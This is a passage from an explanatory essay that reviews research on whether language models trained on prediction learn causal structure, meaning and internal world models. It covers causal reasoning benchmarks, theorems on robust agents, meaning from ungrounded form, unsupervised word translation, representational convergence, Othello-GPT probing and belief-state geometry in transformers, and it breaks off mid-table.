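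Some reports of actions are less useful than the engineer's notes. A doctor who writes "we gave her the drug and she recovered" is reporting an action, but the doctor chose which patient to treat. In the invented example, a predictor trained on thousands of such reports would wrongly learn that the drug saves lives. To avoid this mistake, it would need reports of randomized trials or a description of how doctors choose their patients, and it would have to give these more weight than the case reports. Medical writing contains plenty of such trial reports and descriptions, but also a good deal of bad causal reasoning.

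### Causal parrots

Zečević, Willig and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Parrots*, call the presence of causal statements in training text a "loop hole" in the theorem, but they think it only lets a model recite those statements. A person can learn that temperature falls with altitude by measuring both in many places and working out which depends on which, or by reading it on Wikipedia. Zečević and colleagues count only learning from the measurements as understanding. They conjecture that whenever a language model answers a causal question correctly, the answer was in its training text and repeating it was the best way to reduce the training loss. Because text also contains falsehoods, such a model would sometimes be right and sometimes wrong.

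They admit that this would be hard to prove, since it would require tracing the facts back to their sources. Instead, they tested how often models of the time answered correctly. Twenty questions were of the form "If A causes B and B causes C, does A cause C?", with chains of up to ten variables. GPT-3 got 45 percent right, Luminous (from the German company Aleph Alpha) 50 percent and Meta's OPT 20 percent. Adding worked examples to the prompt raised all three scores, and GPT-3 reached 100 percent. Much of the gain for the other two came from giving the same answer to every question, since always answering yes would score 75 percent. GPT-4 got all twenty right without examples, though an earlier version of the study had been online before GPT-4 was trained.

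Another set of questions used invented things called Quab, Blaong and Wahrg. GPT-4 answered all six correctly and GPT-3 answered none. Because the things were invented, GPT-4 wasn't repeating a causal fact about them from its training. It may have learned the general rule that causes form chains and applied it to a new case, which is more than the word "parrot" suggests. But the prompt stated every causal link, so these questions test reasoning from given causes, not the discovery of unknown ones.

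All of these models are long outdated, and their scores don't show what current models can do. A test of a newer model would still have to separate the same abilities: recalling a causal fact, reasoning from causal facts in the prompt, and working out a causal structure that nobody has described. A model could score high on questions about altitude or smoking through recall alone.

The contrast between reciting and understanding is also too sharp. Most people know that smoking causes cancer because they read or heard it, and few have looked at the data. By the functional standard, they understand it if they can use it in a new situation, such as working out how a cigarette tax would affect hospital admissions in thirty years.

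### Learning to experiment by reading about experiments

Lampinen and colleagues tested directly whether a passive learner can go beyond the causal facts in its data. They asked whether an agent could learn to run new experiments by studying a record of past ones, like a student reading a science textbook. Their answer depends on the difference between knowing a causal structure and knowing how to find one. The record can't contain the structure of a system the agent has never met, but it can show a procedure for finding it, such as changing each variable in turn and then using the results.

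In their main experiment, each episode had five variables, A to E, linked by a new, randomly chosen causal structure. An expert first set each variable to a high or low value and saw what happened to the others. It then received a goal, such as making E as large as possible, and chose the best intervention. The researchers trained a transformer-based agent to predict the expert's actions from records of these episodes. As with a language model, training raised the probability of whatever came next in the record, and the agent took no actions of its own during training.

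The training episodes covered 1,277 causal structures, none of which had D affecting E, even indirectly. The researchers then let the agent act in systems where D was the strongest influence on E. It ran its own experiments, discovered the link and earned close to the highest possible reward. Its choices matched the optimal strategy more often than they matched simpler ones, such as repeating the action that had given the highest value or relying on correlations. In a version with ten variables, the agent received a cue about which five were relevant, and it learned to experiment on only those, even for combinations it had never seen.

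Agents needed to intervene during the test to do well. Those that could only watch the variables before choosing did much worse, as the theorem suggests. Less varied training also hurt performance. When trained on 428 structures, the agent handled new ones less well, and when trained on 195, it did poorly.

The researchers also tested Chinchilla, a base model with 70 billion parameters. In a text game, it saw three identical objects and could change the color, shape or texture of one of them to make it unique. It then found out whether choosing that object earned a reward. In each game, only one of the three features determined the reward. After three trials, the model had to choose among new objects, each unique in a different way. The prompt contained four example games, in which only two of the features ever determined the reward. Chinchilla could find and use the third feature in new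 games, but only if the examples included explanations or step-by-step reasoning.

This is good evidence that next-token prediction can teach a strategy for finding causes. It is weaker evidence about what Chinchilla could do unaided, because the researchers picked each prompt as the best of ten on practice games. Chinchilla also depended heavily on the examples. It did drastically worse in games where texture mattered if the expert in the examples stopped experimenting as soon as it found the right feature, so that the examples never showed a change of texture. The agents' worlds were also tiny, with a handful of variables and a fixed list of possible actions.

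### When a causal model is unavoidable

These experiments show that a passive learner can acquire causal knowledge. Sutskever and Hinton make the stronger claim that a good enough predictor must acquire it. The closest thing to a proof is a theorem by Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*. It concerns an agent that makes a decision, such as a diagnosis, from limited information. When someone changes the environment, the agent is told what changed and has to keep making good decisions without retraining. A doctor is in this position after moving to a ward where every patient has already had a certain treatment.

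By the theorem, if the agent decides optimally after every such change, its decisions reveal the causal structure of everything that affects its success, including variables it can't see. The changes include forcing a variable to a value, shifting its value, and randomly mixing such interventions. The result holds for almost all environments. If the agent is only nearly optimal, its decisions reveal an approximate causal model, which may lack weak causal links. When the shortfall from optimal is small, the model's error grows in proportion to it.

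An agent's decisions can reveal which lamp affects the other. Suppose the agent has to guess whether Y is on, without seeing either lamp. It knows that the engineer will force X on with probability p and otherwise force Y off. If Y copies X, Y is on with probability 0.8p, so the best guess changes from "off" to "on" when p passes 0.625. If X copies Y, Y is on with probability 0.5p, and "on" is never the better guess. Someone who saw the agent switch at 0.625 could infer that X affects Y and calculate the strength of the effect as 0.5/0.625, or 0.8. The proof uses switching points like this one to reconstruct the whole model.

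The theorem covers prediction tasks, because a prediction normally doesn't change the thing predicted. But low loss on ordinary text doesn't meet the theorem's conditions. A perfect predictor of the lamp record has zero divergence and can still be wrong about every intervention. Richens and Everitt say that training across many environments gives an agent a reason to learn a causal model, but that the agent can't learn one if its data don't determine it.

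A text predictor might meet the conditions in another way, since a document can describe a change. For example, to continue "The hospital gave the drug to every patient, and the survival rate was", the predictor has to predict the result of an intervention. If it gave the right probabilities after truthful descriptions of every possible intervention on a system, the theorem would apply, and the predictor would have learned that system's causal model. This supports Sutskever's claim in its strictest form, where the predictor is accurate in every context. But real text describes only a small share of possible interventions, and training doesn't penalize errors about the rest.

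The theorem also uses a weak sense of learning a causal model, which is that someone could reconstruct the model from the agent's decisions. They could do the same with an enormous table of correct decisions, so this doesn't show that the agent has internal states corresponding to the model.

### Agents with goals

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, proved a related result about agents that act. Here the environment stays the same and the goals vary. The agent sees the complete state of a finite environment, and someone gives it goals made up of as many as n steps. Suppose that for every such goal its chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible. One can then work out, from its choices alone, the probability P that a given action in a given state leads to a given next state. The error of the estimate P̂ is at most

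|P̂ − P| ≤ √(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

The method offers an agent a choice between two incompatible goals, and the agent's choice shows which one is easier to reach. If an outcome happens half the time and the agent achieves 90 percent of the best possible success on goals of up to 51 steps, the method estimates the outcome's probability to within about 0.11. In experiments with 20 states and five actions, it recovered the probabilities fairly accurately even from agents that failed completely at some goals.

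Richens and colleagues also proved that an agent whose goals all concern the next state needs no model of the world. This result doesn't directly apply to next-token predictors, even though training also scores them one step at a time. The agent in the theorem only picks an action, whereas a predictor outputs probabilities, which are already a model of how text continues. The theorem doesn't address the disputed question of whether the predictor also has a model of the world.

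A model of each action's effects contains only some of the causal information. If a machine has buttons that affect both lamps, X and Y, an agent can plan well by knowing how the pair responds to each button, without knowing whether X drives Y or Y drives X. For that reason, Richens and colleagues conclude that coping with changes to the environment takes strictly more causal knowledge than coping with new goals.

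A base model has no goals of its own, so it meets the conditions of this theorem only if someone prompts it to act as an agent and it succeeds at many kinds of long tasks. Deployed agents come closer to meeting these conditions, but any good model they have of their environment may come partly from reinforcement learning.

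## Can meaning be recovered from text alone?

A reader can learn about causes from text because people write about what they did and what happened next. A reader may also learn some of what the text means, because people write sentences that show which expressions refer to the same thing, such as "The evening star is Venus." A learner with only text could collect many of these clues.

### What assertions give away

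Bender and Koller thought a model couldn't learn to run Java programs by reading source code alone. Some critics replied that programmers also write tests, such as one that sets x to 3 and then asserts that x equals 3. These assertions usually hold, so the code contains hints about what it does.

In *Provable Limitations of Acquiring Meaning from Ungrounded Form*, Merrill, Goldberg and colleagues (2021) worked out what an ideal learner could do with such hints. The learner can make any number of queries about whether two expressions have the same value in a particular context. It must then label each expression so that a separate program can use the labels to tell whether two expressions are equal in any given context.

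A language is strongly transparent if every expression has the same value wherever it occurs, as "2+6" does in arithmetic. Merrill and colleagues proved that the learner can always succeed with such a language. The learner goes through all strings in a fixed order, stops at the first one that equals the given expression, and uses that string's position as the expression's label. If "8" comes ninth in the order and no earlier string has the same value, then "8," "2+6" and "4+4" all get the label 9.

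The labels record which expressions are equal, but not what those expressions stand for. Quine's proxy functions leave these equalities unchanged, so the learner can succeed completely even though reference remains inscrutable.

Variables break strong transparency, because x may be 3 in one program and 7 in another. Merrill and colleagues constructed a family of Python-like languages in which no learner can succeed. Each language has a secret number M, which may be infinite, and the learner must determine whether "n < M" always has the same value as "True." Suppose it asks about every n up to a million and the answer is always yes. M could still be infinite, or it could be a finite number such as 1,000,001, and no finite number of questions can rule out every finite value.

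This is the problem of generalizing from a limited number of cases, and it is milder than Quine's because M has a definite value. The proof also assumes the learner must make no mistakes. If programs never mention an n above a billion, about 30 questions are enough, since the learner can halve the range of possibilities with each question. Merrill and colleagues expect natural language to be harder than code, but they proved nothing about it.

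### A small language that networks learned

In *Transparency Helps Reveal When Language Models Learn Meaning*, Wu, Merrill and colleagues (2022) tried this with real networks. They invented a language of logical expressions built from T and F (true and false) and the symbols ∧, ∨ and ¬ (and, or, not). They trained a next-token predictor the size of the smallest GPT-2 on 819 million strings such as (T∧F)=(F∨F), whose two sides have the same value. T and F never appeared alone on either side of the equals sign, so no string directly gave the value of an expression.

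The network learned the language almost perfectly. A simple classifier using the network's internal states was 98.8 percent accurate at judging whether two new expressions were equal, compared with 50 percent for an untrained network. But the training strings had to make the use of "=" clear. When Wu and colleagues left out strings of the form a=a, accuracy stayed at chance.

They then changed the meanings so that (¬T) or (¬F) in one part of an expression could reverse what T or F meant in another part. The classifier's accuracy fell to 79.9 percent, so this dependence on context made the language harder to learn, but not impossible.

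The transparent version has the same ambiguity as the electronic gate that computes either "and" or "or," depending on how one reads its voltages. Reversing the meanings of T, F, ∧ and ∨ leaves every training string as it was:

| Symbols | Usual reading | Reversed reading |
|---|---|---|
| T | true | false |
| F | false | true |
| ∧ | and | or |
| ∨ | or | and |
| ¬ | not | not |
| (T∧F)=(F∨F) | Both sides are false | Both sides are true |

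Every equation that holds on the usual reading also holds on the reversed one, so nothing in the training data or the trained network can show whether T means truth or falsehood. Ordinary text is more informative than these equations, because people mostly write sentences they believe. On the reversed reading of English, writers would usually assert things they thought were false. Quine's linguist uses the same kind of evidence when she identifies "and" by noting which sentences speakers accept.

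English isn't strongly transparent either. Wu and colleagues prove this using referential opacity, which Quine studied. "Superman" and "Clark Kent" refer to the same person, but Lois Lane may believe that Superman is a hero without believing that Clark Kent is. They tested whether the largest GPT-2 and a large version of BERT represent this opacity. Replacing "Lao" with "the official language of Laos" doesn't affect whether "He speaks Lao" is true, but replacing "Yuri Gagarin" with "the first person in space" can change whether "She wants to meet Yuri Gagarin" is true. When a sentence contained both a verb like "speaks" and a verb like "wants," classifiers using the models' internal states scored 50.4 and 51.0 percent, about chance.

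Both models are long outdated, so this is weak evidence about current ones. Wu and colleagues also suspect that people without training would get many of these pairs wrong.

### Entailment from probabilities

One sentence entails another if the second must be true whenever the first is. Merrill, Warstadt and Linzen (2022), in *Entailment Semantics Can Be Extracted from an Ideal Language Model*, proved that perfect next-token probabilities can reveal entailment, given certain assumptions about writers. In the simplest case, writers pick sentences at random from those they believe. Then x entails y exactly when

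p(xy) = p(xx)

That is, after writing x, the writer is as likely to write y as to repeat x.

Suppose a third of writers believe John has no cats, a third believe he has one and a third believe he has two. Their language has only three sentences: "John has no cats," "John has a cat" and "John has two cats." Writers who believe he has two cats write "John has two cats" half the time and "John has a cat" the other half. The other writers never write "John has two cats." The probability that someone writes "John has two cats" and then "John has a cat" is 1/3 × 1/2 × 1/2, or 1/12. The probability of writing "John has two cats" twice is also 1/12, so the test finds that having two cats entails having a cat. In the other direction, the probability of "John has a cat" followed by "John has two cats" is still 1/12, but the probability of "John has a cat" twice is 5/12, because people who believe he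 has one cat write nothing else. These probabilities differ, so the test correctly finds no entailment.

Real writers don't choose at random, so the main theorem assumes that they try to be informative and brief, and gain nothing by stating what the reader already knows. The test then becomes

p(xy)/p(x$) = p(yy)/p(y$)

where $ marks the end of the text. If x entails y, adding y after x is as pointless as writing y twice. Estimating these probabilities by counting sentences would take about 10¹⁰ sentences for four-word examples, roughly the size of GPT-3's training data, and 10¹⁷ for ten-word ones. A language model might need far less text because it can estimate the probability of sentences it has never seen.

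Merrill, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Can You Learn Semantics Through Next-Word Prediction?*, tried the test on models from GPT-2 to Llama 2, using four broad collections of human-labeled sentence pairs. The probabilities distinguished entailment well above chance, and generally did so better in models that predicted text more accurately. But the models gave higher probability to sentences that followed from the preceding text than to other sentences, the opposite of what the theorem implies, which is that writers should avoid such sentences. The original test worked only for some special cases, such as sentences whose entailment depends on "and" or "or."

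The likely reason is that people repeat themselves. One restaurant reviewer complained about a lemon in a beer and then added, "Not an orange- a lemon." Other writers end with a conclusion that follows from what they have said. Merrill and colleagues found that between 0.24 and 1.88 percent of sentences in six collections of text followed from the sentences just before them. For writers of the kind the theorem assumes, the figure would be at most about 0.005 percent.

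These experiments are good evidence that prediction makes a network sensitive to relations of meaning. They also show how much interpretation depends on assumptions about people. Someone who trusted the theorem and had no labeled examples would have read most of the scores backwards, much as Quine's linguist would misread speakers' answers if she took "Evet" to mean no. Even a perfect test for entailment would not settle what words refer to, because reinterpretations like Putnam's cats and cherries leave the truth value of every sentence unchanged in every possible situation.

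### Translation without a dictionary

A program that translates an unknown language from text alone has even less evidence than Quine's linguist. In *Word Translation Without Parallel Data*, Conneau, Lample and colleagues (2017) showed that such a program can still translate single words. Their program starts with a set of word vectors for each language. Each vector is a list of 300 numbers computed from the contexts in which a word appears on Wikipedia, so words with similar contexts have similar vectors. The vectors for each language form a cloud of points.

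The program looks for a rotation that lays one cloud over the other. A second network learns to distinguish rotated Spanish words from English ones, and training adjusts the rotation until the network no longer can. The program then pairs common words that are each other's nearest neighbors and uses the pairs to refine the rotation. Finally, it translates each word as the closest one in the other language, with a correction for words that lie close to too many others.

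The researchers tested it on 1,500 words for each pair of languages, with 200,000 possible answers, and compared it with a similar program that started from a dictionary of 5,000 words:

| Translation | Correct without a dictionary | Correct with a dictionary |
|---|---|---|
| Spanish to English | 83.3% | 82.9% |
| English to French | 82.3% | 81.1% |
| English to German | 74.0% | 73.5% |
| English to Russian | 44.0% | 51.7% |
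| English to Chinese | 32.5% | 42.7% |
| English to Esperanto | 28.2% | 29.3% |

Even the lowest of these scores is far above chance, which is one in 200,000. There are about 10^973,350 ways to pair 200,000 words with 200,000 others, but a rotation in 300 dimensions has only 44,850 adjustable numbers. The assumption that the languages differ by a rotation therefore excludes almost every possible dictionary, and the best remaining one matches human translations much of the time. Dictionaries also tended to be more accurate when the fit was closer, so Conneau and colleagues could choose the best version of their program without using any correct translations.

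Success depended on how similar the texts in the two languages were. For English to Italian, accuracy was 66.2 percent with vectors from Wikipedia but only 45.1 percent with vectors from general web pages. Conneau and colleagues attribute most of the difference to the texts, because Wikipedias in different languages use words in similar combinations. Starting from a dictionary didn't prevent the drop. Their method, which trains two networks against each other, also often fails for very different languages, according to *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026), but a later method that compares each word's pattern of similarities to other words works even for English and Finnish.

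People have deciphered scripts by combining patterns in the text with guesses about the world. In 1952 the architect Michael Ventris deciphered Linear B, a script of Bronze Age Greece, without a bilingual text. He used changes in word endings to work out which signs shared a consonant or a vowel. He then guessed that certain words were the names of Cretan towns, and the sounds this gave the signs spelled Greek words. A tablet published soon afterwards supported him, because words he read as "tripod" stood next to drawings of tripods. Patterns in the script narrowed the possibilities, but he also needed the names of real towns and a language that scholars already knew.

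### Whales and food webs

In *A Theory of Unsupervised Translation Motivated by Understanding Animal Communication* (2022), Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues asked when such translation is possible in principle. They were thinking of sperm whales, whose communication may share no grammar with ours. Their example uses three Welsh sentences, "bwytaodd siarc siarc," "bwytaodd eog bennog" and "bwytaodd siarc eog," and four English ones, "sharks eat salmon," "salmon eat herring," "sharks eat sharks" and "herring eat mysidacea" (small crustaceans).

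"Bwytaodd" and "eat" appear in every sentence, so they probably match. Only "siarc" and "sharks" occur twice in one sentence. "Eog" must then be salmon, because it is the other thing sharks eat, and "bennog" is herring. The solution uses only the pattern of which animals eat which, and requires no knowledge of Welsh.

For randomly generated food webs, Goldwasser and colleagues proved that, with high probability, the best-fitting translation has an error of at most a constant times

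log n/(α²d) + (1/α) √(r log n/m)

Here n and r are the numbers of animals in the known and unknown languages, d is the average number of links per animal, α measures how closely the two webs agree, and m is the number of sentences in the unknown language. More text shrinks only the term containing m. The other term shrinks as d grows, so less agreement between the webs is needed when the animals have more links.

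The term that doesn't depend on m covers ambiguities that remain however much text there is. Suppose herring and sprats eat the same things and have the same predators. A translator could swap their names and every sentence about eating would still be true. Text on another subject, such as size, would reveal the mistake. Accidental symmetries like this become rarer as a language gets richer, but Quine's proxy functions, which reinterpret every relation along with the names, can't be ruled out by text on any subject.

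The theory also assumes part of what Quine denied. It defines a correct translation as the one that a mermaid fluent in both whale and English would give, and measures errors against hers. Quine would ask whether two equally fluent mermaids might give incompatible translations. The theorems can't settle this because they take one mermaid's translations as given.

### Do networks converge on one model of the world?

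If languages have similar structure because they describe the same world, networks trained on different data might also learn similar representations. *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings* (Jha, Zhang et al., 2025) tested this with embedding models, which turn a whole passage into one vector. Two such models may give the same passage unrelated vectors. The paper's method, vec2vec, learns to convert one model's vectors into the other's without using any passage encoded by both. It is trained to find a conversion that produces vectors resembling the target model's, recovers the original vector when reversed, and keeps the vectors of similar passages similar.

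Jha and colleagues trained it on a million passages per model, drawn from search questions and Wikipedia. They then converted the vector of a new passage and found the nearest of 8,192 real vectors. Across twenty conversions between five text models, this was the right one 82 to 100 percent of the time. Six conversions were easy because the vectors already matched almost perfectly before conversion. In the other fourteen, the unconverted vectors almost never matched.

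The method is fragile, however. In one conversion, it was right 81 percent of the time with 50,000 vectors from the source model but only 1 percent with 10,000. On hospital records, which differ a lot from Wikipedia, most conversions were right 60 percent of the time or less, and two were right only 1 percent of the time. Converting vectors into those of CLIP, a model trained on pictures as well as text, worked at most 35 percent of the time. The five text models were all trained on human text, so their agreement is weaker evidence about the world than agreement between a text model and one trained only on pictures.

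Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed in 2024 that as networks improve, their representations converge on a shared statistical model of reality, whether the networks learn from words or pictures. They called this the Platonic representation hypothesis. Researchers usually test it by giving pictures to one network and their captions to another, then checking whether items that are close together in one network's representations are also close together in the other's. Agreement rose as language models became more capable.

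Later work weakened the claim. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) found that larger networks can look more alike by chance, partly because researchers report the best match among all pairs of layers and larger networks have more layers to try. The paper measured this effect by shuffling the captions. After correcting for it, most of the convergence in overall shape disappeared, but the similarity in which items are neighbors remained. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) found that networks also increasingly match in which links join the whole collection together, but match much less in the exact distances.

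Even the agreement about neighbors depends on how fine the comparison is. When *Back into Plato's Cave* (2026) increased the collection from 1,024 items to millions, agreement about a few nearest neighbors fell, but agreement about the nearest one percent stayed stable, as one would expect if the networks shared broad categories but not fine distinctions. Some of the mismatch may come from poor captions. *Platonic Representations under Lossy Observations* (2026) reports that correcting for them changes which models look most alike, and *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?* (2026) still finds the trend in newer models when the captions are clean and informative. But text and picture networks remain much less alike than two networks of the same kind. In *Persistent Representational Misalignment Induces Vision-Language Model Failures*, Gideoni, Gelberg and colleagues (2026) attribute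 part of the difference to the data and don't expect larger models to remove it.

The surviving agreement still partly answers Benzon, who thought a text predictor could approximate only what is in writers' minds. A network trained on pictures has learned nothing from writers, so any structure it shares with a text model probably comes from things people see and write about.

### What a translator already has to know

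*Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs* (2026) states one assumption behind all this work. It proves that certain networks trained on different kinds of data learn the same representation, up to a rotation, if the data all show the same world and training pairs data that show the same state of it. (JEPAs are a kind of network LeCun favors.) Translation programs rely on a similar assumption. If Conneau's program received an encyclopedia from Twin Earth, written before anyone there knew chemistry, it would match their word for XYZ with our "water," and the fit would be excellent. A good fit shows that two languages have the same structure. We infer that Spanish and English are also about the same things because we already know that their speakers share a planet.

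Quine never denied that translation works, so he wouldn't have objected to translating "conejo" as "rabbit." The experiments are some evidence against his stronger thesis, that whole translation manuals could conflict and fit equally well. Among the simple word-for-word manuals that the programs can express, those that fit better tend to agree more with human translators, and a defender of Quine would have to produce a rival that fits as well. But the experiments can't rule out a rival outside this narrow class. They also provide no evidence about reference, since an accurate Spanish–English dictionary would stay accurate if "conejo" and "rabbit" both referred to rabbit parts.

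Piantadosi and Hill count the alignment of word vectors as evidence that models have learned conceptual roles. They compare text to a measurement of one quantity in a complicated physical system. Mathematicians have shown that a long enough record of a single quantity can sometimes reveal the geometry of the whole many-dimensional system. The comparison fits Sutskever's idea of text as a projection of the world well. But the mathematics recovers the geometry only up to a smooth change of coordinates, and doesn't identify which physical quantities the coordinates measure.

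A translator avoids this difficulty by understanding one of the two languages. An English speaker who reads the program's dictionary learns that "conejo" means rabbit, but the program only found a way to match two clouds of points. A base model trained only on text is in the program's position, however many languages the text includes. Bender and Koller's octopus could do better if it had a language of its own. It shares tides, storms and fish with the people on the islands, and by Goldwasser and colleagues' result, translating a rich enough language requires only limited common ground. The octopus might then learn what "fish" means from the messages on the cable, and perhaps work out that a coconut is something hard that floats.

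## What has been found inside trained predictors

Researchers can record every number inside a neural network as it processes text, whereas nobody could observe the inside of Bender and Koller's octopus. They can therefore test premises 4 and 5 of the prediction argument, that training on prediction produces internal states that track the source of the text. The clearest experiments use small networks and sequences that the researchers generated themselves, so they know exactly what the source was.

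### A network that reads lists of moves

In the board game Othello, two players take turns placing discs on 64 squares. Each new disc must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a straight line between itself and another disc of its own color, and the trapped discs change color. A player has to know the color of every disc to know which moves are legal, and a single move can change the color of several discs.

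In *Emergent World Representations* (2022), Li, Hopkins and colleagues trained a small transformer, Othello-GPT, to predict the next move in a game of Othello from the moves so far. The network received each game only as a list of squares, such as F4, with no board, rules or colors. It learned from 20 million games of random legal moves. After training, the move it ranked most likely was illegal only 0.01 percent of the time, compared with 93 percent before training. Memorizing games can't explain this, because another copy trained without any games that began with C5, one of the four possible openings, still had an error rate of only 0.02 percent.

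They then trained probes, which are simple classifiers that take a network's internal activity as input, to classify each square as black, white or empty. The best probe misclassified about 1.7 percent of squares. The same kind of probe misclassified about a quarter of squares when applied to a network with random weights.

A probe can find information that the network doesn't use, so Li and colleagues also changed the network's activity while it was running. They picked a square, adjusted the activity until the probe's output for that square switched to a disc of the other color, and let the network predict a move. The adjustment reduced the average difference between its predictions and the legal moves on the altered board from 2.68 moves to 0.12. The method worked equally well for positions that no legal game can reach, where the average fell from 2.59 to 0.06. The network couldn't have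 been recalling what usually came next in these positions, since no training game led to them, and on this evidence Othello-GPT has a world model.

Simpler probes, which only add up weighted activity, were wrong about at least 20 percent of squares. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found why. The network records whether a disc belongs to the player whose turn it is or to the opponent, so its code for a black disc changes every turn. When they trained a simple probe to classify squares as "mine," "yours" or "empty," it was right 99.6 percent of the time. They could then flip a disc in the network's model of the board by adding a vector to the network's activity at each layer.

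The main doubt is about how the network works out the board. From about the middle of the game, it often had the right moves at an earlier layer than the complete board, whereas Nanda and colleagues had expected it to establish the position first and then find the legal moves. They suggested that the network contains several circuits, groups of connected parts that together carry out a computation, and that some are shortcuts for late positions, where most empty squares are legal moves. Changing the board model still changed the predictions in late games, so the shortcuts hadn't replaced the board model.

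In 2024, researchers in a training program with Nanda extended this work in an interim report. They found evidence that Othello-GPT works out the board with many separate rules, each covering a few neighboring squares. Their best guess was that the model has no single general procedure, though they couldn't rule one out.

That is roughly what we would expect from Krishnan's comparison with epicycles. But the local rules together keep an accurate record of one changing board, and the network uses that record, so it can have both a world model and a collection of narrow rules. It may still fail in unusual positions that its rules don't cover.

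Random games are also easy to model, because only the rules and the position affect the next move. Li and colleagues trained another copy on about 112,000 championship games, whose players were trying to win. Its top prediction was illegal 5 percent of the time, and the best probe misclassified 9.4 percent of squares. Its predictions depended on many squares that did not affect whether a move was legal, as expected if it was also predicting which moves strong players would choose. Human games are more like ordinary text than random games are, but this training set was also more than a hundred times smaller, so it is hard to say why the model's representation of the board was less accurate. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (Yuan and Søgaard, 2025) repeats the Othello work with seven language models and reports up to 99 percent accuracy in matching their activity to the board.

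### Beliefs about a hidden state

The moves in an Othello game determine the whole position, but most text leaves its source partly hidden, so a good predictor needs a belief state, meaning probabilities for the source's possible hidden states. *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (Shai, Marzen and colleagues, 2024) tested whether transformers form belief states. The paper quotes Sutskever's remark about "the underlying reality" behind a token as an informal version of the idea.

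Their main example is a source with three hidden states that writes the letters A, B and C. In one version, the source stays in the same state 90 percent of the time at each step and moves to each of the other states 5 percent of the time. It then writes a letter. State 1 writes A 85 percent of the time and B and C 7.5 percent of the time each. State 2 favors B in the same way, and state 3 favors C. Bayes's rule gives the correct beliefs after each sequence:

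| Letters so far | Probability of state 1 | Probability of state 2 | Probability of state 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 |
| A | 0.850 | 0.075 | 0.075 |
| A, A | 0.975 | 0.013 | 0.013 |
| A, B | 0.355 | 0.593 | 0.052 |
| B, A | 0.593 | 0.355 | 0.052 |

Three probabilities that add up to one correspond to a point in a triangle, where each corner represents certainty about one state. Reading an A squeezes the triangle into a smaller, distorted one toward corner 1, and the other letters do the same at their own corners. Each further letter produces three smaller copies of the pattern so far, so the possible beliefs form a fractal.

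Shai and colleagues trained a transformer on such sequences, then looked for a linear map from the 64 numbers in its final layer to the triangle. The map they found reproduced the fractal. They checked that the fitting hadn't forced the data into this shape. A map fitted to 20 percent of the inputs also worked for the other 80 percent, and when they shuffled the beliefs among the inputs, the best map sent every point to the center of the triangle. The fractal emerged gradually during training and became more accurate as the loss fell.

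In this example, though, the next-letter probabilities are enough to calculate the belief state, so any accurate predictor's output contains it in some form. A harder test used a data source that produces two random bits, then a third that is 1 if the first two differ and 0 if they match, and then starts again. After reading the first bit, a predictor should give the second bit even odds regardless of the first. One step later, it needs the first bit to predict the third.

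The network kept such distinctions. Differences between belief states explained 95 percent of the variation in the distances between its internal states, while differences between next-bit predictions explained only 31 percent. The belief state was spread across several layers, with no single layer containing all of it. The theorem about causal states doesn't require a transformer to store the first bit in this way, because the transformer can look back at that bit. A transformer built by hand predicts this source perfectly without representing the belief states linearly. The experiment is therefore evidence about what training tends to find (premise 5), rather than about what prediction requires.

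Shai and colleagues didn't test whether the network uses these beliefs to calculate the next ones. Their sources were also tiny, with three to five hidden states and a vocabulary of two or three tokens. Ordinary language would have far more hidden states than a network has internal dimensions, so a network would have to compress its beliefs.

It could do so by keeping separate beliefs about separate things. Twenty independent switches have more than a million joint settings, but twenty probabilities are enough to describe a belief about them. *Transformers learn factored representations* (2026) reports evidence that transformers divide up their beliefs this way. *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text* (2026) describes a more realistic test, in which a hidden variable with eight states influenced natural-looking text, and reports that the model tracked the probabilities of these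 states.

### A compact description of something that wasn't there

Sutskever expects compression to lead a network to the process that produced its text. But *Neural networks leverage nominally quantum and post-quantum representations* (Riechers, Elliott and Shai, 2025) reports networks whose very compact descriptions of their data don't match the process that actually produced it.

One of their sources writes the tokens 0, 1, 2 and 3. An ideal predictor can summarize everything it has read in two numbers, u and v, which give the probabilities of the next token:

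P(0) = 0.25 + 0.069v  
P(1) = 0.25 − 0.069v  
P(2) = 0.25 + 0.069u  
P(3) = 0.25 − 0.069u

Both numbers start at zero, and a fixed formula updates them after each token. If the first token is 0, for example, v rises to 0.27 and the probability of another 0 rises from 25 to 26.9 percent. The same two numbers describe the state of a qubit, the basic unit of memory in a quantum computer. No hidden Markov model with a finite number of states can generate this process.

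Riechers and colleagues trained transformers and several kinds of recurrent network on the tokens. A linear map from the networks' activity recovered the two numbers. After this mapping, the similarities between internal states matched those between qubit states with an R² of at least 0.99. The match to an ordinary model that remembers only the last three tokens was weaker, with an R² between 0.42 and 0.56.

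The process has no finite ordinary model, so the comparison used a 64-state approximation and doesn't show that the networks found a shorter description than the best ordinary model. The test is also easier than it looks, since one can read u and v off the correct next-token probabilities. But the networks also learned the compact description for another source, with only two tokens, where that isn't possible.

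The researchers generated all of this text on ordinary, non-quantum computers. They point out that many different mechanisms can produce the same process, and that a network receives only the tokens. The form of its beliefs therefore depends on the statistics of the tokens and not on the mechanism. They conclude that networks do learn a kind of world model, but that for some sources this model doesn't follow the physics of "a classical or even quantum reality."

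These experiments support Sutskever's view that prediction leads networks to a compact structure behind the data, but they count against his further claim that this structure is the reality that produced the tokens. If someone changed a line in the program that generated the sequences, a network that tracks an imaginary qubit would have no basis for predicting the result, much like the predictor that didn't model the two coins.

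### Concepts, facts and principles in large models

For language models, researchers rarely know the correct hidden states, so they look for recognizable parts of the computation. Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, sort the results into three grades of understanding:

| Grade | What the model has learned | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Conceptual | To connect the many ways in which one thing can appear | Recognizing the Golden Gate Bridge from different descriptions |
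| State of the world | Facts that connect concepts, and how to keep track of changes | Michael Jordan is a basketball player |
| Principled | A general rule that replaces a collection of memorized cases | A method of calculating that works for new numbers |

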